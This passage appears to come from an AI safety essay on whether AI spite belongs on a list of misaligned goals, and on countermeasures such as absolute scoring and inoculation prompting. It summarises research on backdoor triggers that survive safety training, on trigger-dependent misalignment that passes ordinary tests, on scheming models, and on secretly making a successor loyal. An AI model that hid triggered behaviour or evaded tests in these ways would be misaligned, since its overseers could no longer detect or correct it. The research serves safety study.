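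It is easier to explain why an AI would seek power than why it would be spiteful, but power-seeking is hard to distinguish from the other goals on the list. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues chose misaligned actions that would help with a wide range of goals, so an AI that wanted reward, paperclips or a rival's ruin could pick the same answer. Limiting what an AI can access also works against nearly all of these goals. By contrast, removing zero-sum games from training is a precaution against spite that developers would be unlikely to consider if they were worried only about paperclips.

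### Changing what training rewards

Macé and colleagues proposed most of the countermeasures, which are based on the ways spite could arise. The simplest is to select agents on absolute performance. In the earlier example, where an agent loses 1 to make its only rival lose 3, the harm would then count as a loss of 1 for the agent instead of a gain of 2.

Developers who have to rank agents could instead reward them for helping each other. If the bonus is $w$ times the rival's payoff, the same harm changes the agent's score by $2 - 3w$, so harming the rival still raises the score if $w$ is below two-thirds.

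Macé and colleagues would also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method such as debate needs a contest. They would remove games like Chicken too, because a player known to be aggressive does well when others back off. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) proposes testing the effect of zero-sum games by comparing models trained only on them with models that also train on cooperative or mixed games.

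For systems that learn from people, developers can filter out vengeful demonstrations and tell demonstrators how to behave towards other agents. They can also look for demonstrations in which negotiators overestimate how far their interests conflict, as people often do. A model that copied these could learn to treat every deal as a fight, even though the negotiators wished no one ill.

Filtering has to be thorough, because a small amount of bad data can have effects that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they asked for answers as Python strings, which resemble the code in training, 22.3% were misaligned.

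The last of these proposals is an adversarial search, in which developers look for situations that make a model act spitefully and penalize it for doing so. This could catch forms of spite that nobody predicted. It could also produce what Forethought calls a "shallow" fix, which covers only the kinds of cases developers can test.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes developers can't remove examples of bad behaviour from the training data, because those examples also teach something useful. With *inoculation prompting*, they keep the examples but add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction afterwards. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's character in general.

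Two groups described the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the broad malice with all three, even though one dataset contained only harmless preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

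The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), came closer to testing hostility. In their own *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a small model on Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response" during training made the model's later replies less harassing and, if anything, slightly more persuasive. Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system didn't work. In most of their tests, the instructions that brought out the bad behaviour most strongly before training protected best against it afterwards.

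Wichers and colleagues note that developers need to know what behaviour they want to prevent before they can ask for it. This is a practical reason to put spite on the list. A general instruction to be evil may cover some spite, as the recorder solos suggest, but it might not cover excessive punishment of cheats, which people often describe as justice.

In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found a serious weakness in inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that makes it take on the persona of Hitler, with an inoculating instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so under normal conditions, but they did so nearly every time when the instruction was restored. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona. *Inoculation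 Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem when bad examples are marked with an invented word. One cue resembling the training instructions raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

This weakness matters more for punitiveness than for many other traits, because punitiveness depends on a trigger. A model that turns cruel only when someone mentions cheating would pass any test that doesn't mention it.

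In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's roughly halved misalignment under the original instruction, from 21.6% to 11.6%. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5% of the examples, which showed the good behaviour without the bad. They repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training data, paired them with varied ordinary instructions, and inoculated the rest. Less bad behaviour leaked under unrelated prompts, and the models kept more of the good behaviour. The method depends on careful sorting, since putting bad examples in the clean group increased the leakage. It also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on request.

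*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small add-on to the network. Researchers train the add-on to produce the bad trait, attach it while the model learns its task, and then remove it. This method left fewer surprising triggers than prompting did, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says it also works on traits that no prompt reliably brings out. None of these experiments tested for spite in the strict sense, which would require checking whether a model would give something up to hurt someone.

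### Telling spite from justified deterrence

Developers will want AIs to punish cheating sometimes, so they can't penalize every punishment. Suppose punishing a cheater lowers an agent's payoff by 2 and the cheater's by 10. If others hear about the punishment, they leave the agent alone, which raises its payoff by 5. An agent that only wants to deter gains 3 by punishing in public and loses 2 by punishing in secret. An agent with a weight $\lambda$ of −0.3 on the cheater's payoff gains 6 in public and 1 in secret, so it punishes either way.

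Crockett and colleagues used secret punishment to study revenge in people, and a similar test would suit AIs, though the results would need careful interpretation. *Does suffering suffice?* points out that people punished significantly more when the punishment was not hidden, and that those who punish in secret may be following a habit of protecting their reputation. A model that learned from people could have picked up that habit without any wish to hurt.

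A more awkward case is an agent that always punishes cheats, even in secret, because a known policy of doing so discourages cheating. Macé and colleagues think developers might want this in principle, though it may be difficult in practice. Such an agent would fail the secret-punishment test even though its weight on spite is zero.

Varying the severity of the punishment could separate the two. Testers could let the agent pay 1 more to raise the cheat's loss from 10 to 20, while others learn only that it punished, not how severely. The extra loss would then deter nobody, so paying for it makes sense only if $\lambda$ is below −0.1. An agent that follows a rule about severity could still mislead the testers, so they would need to vary the rule as well.

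### When the work could matter even if alignment fails

Separate work on spite is useful mainly if alignment fails, but developers who can't make an AI care about people probably can't choose its other goals either. Forethought answers that some properties may be easier to influence than others. Willingness to accept correction, for example, could be unnatural for an AI to learn, but spite wouldn't necessarily be as hard to change.

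Stastny (2025) gives a further reason in *Plan B*. A schemer behaves well in training whatever its long-term goal is, so training may do little to determine that goal, and a weak influence might be enough to change it.

He tested the general idea by training GPT-3.5 to reply "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a trigger appeared. He then trained it, without the trigger, to answer everything in lowercase. In one version the trigger still worked every time, but about half of the meows were in lowercase. So the second round of training changed the form of the hidden behaviour without removing it.

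A later experiment used models that gave dangerous information in response to a trigger. Ordinary safety training barely changed this behavior. Training the models to prefer refusals over useless answers, and useless answers over dangerous ones, made the triggered answers much less dangerous. This result may be less impressive than it looks. Stastny expected training on refusals in German to work quite well too, because training on unlikely answers strongly affects language models. The researchers also installed the trigger themselves, and an installed trigger is a poor substitute for a goal that an AI is trying to protect.

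Whether such an influence would last depends on which of the two pictures of training described earlier is right. Macé and colleagues take this distinction, known as *path dependence*, from the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* When path dependence is high, separate training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model learned early. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes a simple case in which two early features each make a different later feature easier to learn, and the two later features exclude each other. If early contests taught an AI to weaken whoever was ahead, and early joint tasks would instead have taught it to keep its partner working, developers would need to change the early tasks.

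If path dependence is low, the AI's goal depends only on the final objective and the network's *inductive biases* (the kinds of solution it tends to learn), so developers would have to change the objective itself. Changing it helps only if the AI's goal ends up being some natural version of the objective. If the biases favour a schemer with an unrelated goal, a kinder objective may not affect that goal.

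There is some evidence that early training has lasting effects, and that these effects are hard to predict. Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch, giving one of them extra text about well-behaved AIs. After identical later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, that model chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, against 34% for a model given no extra text. Adding the text only in the last tenth of the first stage of training gave most of the benefit, so most of the effect did not depend on including it from the start. Unexpectedly, a model given extra text about *misaligned* AIs also ended up less misaligned than the model given no extra text.

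### Arguments against a separate entry

Yudkowsky's complaint about film villains is still partly right, because an entry for spite could lead people to look for hatred and overlook an AI that would kill them without it. But the test for spite is whether an AI harms others even when doing so sets back its other goals, which doesn't require it to feel anything. "Power-seeking," which is already on the list, also sounds fairly human. Listing spite with a low probability would do more to prevent the misunderstanding than leaving it out.

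The worry about attention is more serious, since few people work on AI goals and every new row leaves them less time for the others. Macé and colleagues partly accept this, and say they would spend less time on spite if developers turned out not to train AIs in ways that favour it. But developers who are already designing a multi-agent task can decide in an afternoon how to score it. A large programme of adversarial testing would be harder to justify without better evidence that spite occurs.

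Less spiteful AIs might also be easier to exploit, since open spite raised a responder's share in the earlier ultimatum game from 1 unit to 34. But a responder known to refuse anything below 34 as a rule would do equally well, and the rule would give it no reason to hurt the proposer once the bargaining is over. The difficulty is getting others to believe that it will follow the rule. Spite could also stop well-meaning AIs from forming alliances against misaligned ones. Macé and colleagues recommend reducing spite, but they think doing so is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

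Finally, writing about hostile AI adds to the text that future models learn from. Tice and colleagues found that this kind of text has some effect. Removing most existing discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 31%. Adding new documents about misaligned AIs, about 1% of the training text, raised them only from 45% to 51%, and made no difference on questions about situations the documents didn't cover. One more row on a list is a vanishingly small addition by comparison. Documents about AIs behaving well reduced the figure to 9%, so developers have a better remedy than asking researchers to keep quiet. (The documents concerned power-seeking and deception more than cruelty, so the effect of text about spite could differ.)

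### Is spite the right entry?

Spite may be too narrow. Macé and colleagues mention risk-seeking and excessive concern for honour or status as other preferences that make conflict more likely. Risk-seeking can look remarkably like spite at the bargaining table. In the earlier example, two agents could divide 100 units or fight for an even chance of winning 60. An agent that values resources by their square would rather fight than accept less than 42.4, because

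$$x^2 \ge 0.5 \times 60^2 \quad\text{means}\quad x \ge 42.4$$

A spiteful agent with a weight of −0.5 on its rival's payoff refused anything below 43.3. It and the risk-seeking agent are almost equally hard to satisfy, though the risk-seeker has no ill will. Only the spiteful agent would accept a loss to hurt a rival after the bargaining had ended.

Status-seeking overlaps with spite more directly, and absolute scoring addresses both motives, so it hardly needs a separate row.

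*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues for a different category, fanaticism, which it defines as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. By its count, this combination was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Fanatics refuse compromise and overestimate their chances of winning, so they are likely to fight even when a deal would suit them better.

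The same work includes a survey of 1,084 people that also found alarming levels of punitiveness. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14% of respondents agreed that we should create hell if it doesn't exist, said that evil people should suffer unbearably forever, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19 to 25%. A model that learns from people could pick up this punitiveness from many of them.

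Fanaticism describes human history better than spite does, and it includes resistance to correction, which spite does not. But it combines several traits that an AI might not have together, since an AI could be certain without hating anyone, or punitive without being certain. It is also harder to say which training would produce fanaticism. Scoring an agent relative to its rivals gives it a definite negative weight on their scores, but nothing comparable is known for fanaticism. Fanaticism is probably the more useful category for people who control AI, but spite is easier to test for and address in goals that arise in training.

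A broad row for conflict-prone preferences would cover all of these, but it could become as hard to interpret as the row that proxies and convergent goals share on the *AI 2027* list. It would therefore need separate estimates for punitiveness, hostility to outsiders and general spite. Punitiveness should probably get the highest estimate, because it is common in people and the models in economic games readily paid to punish.
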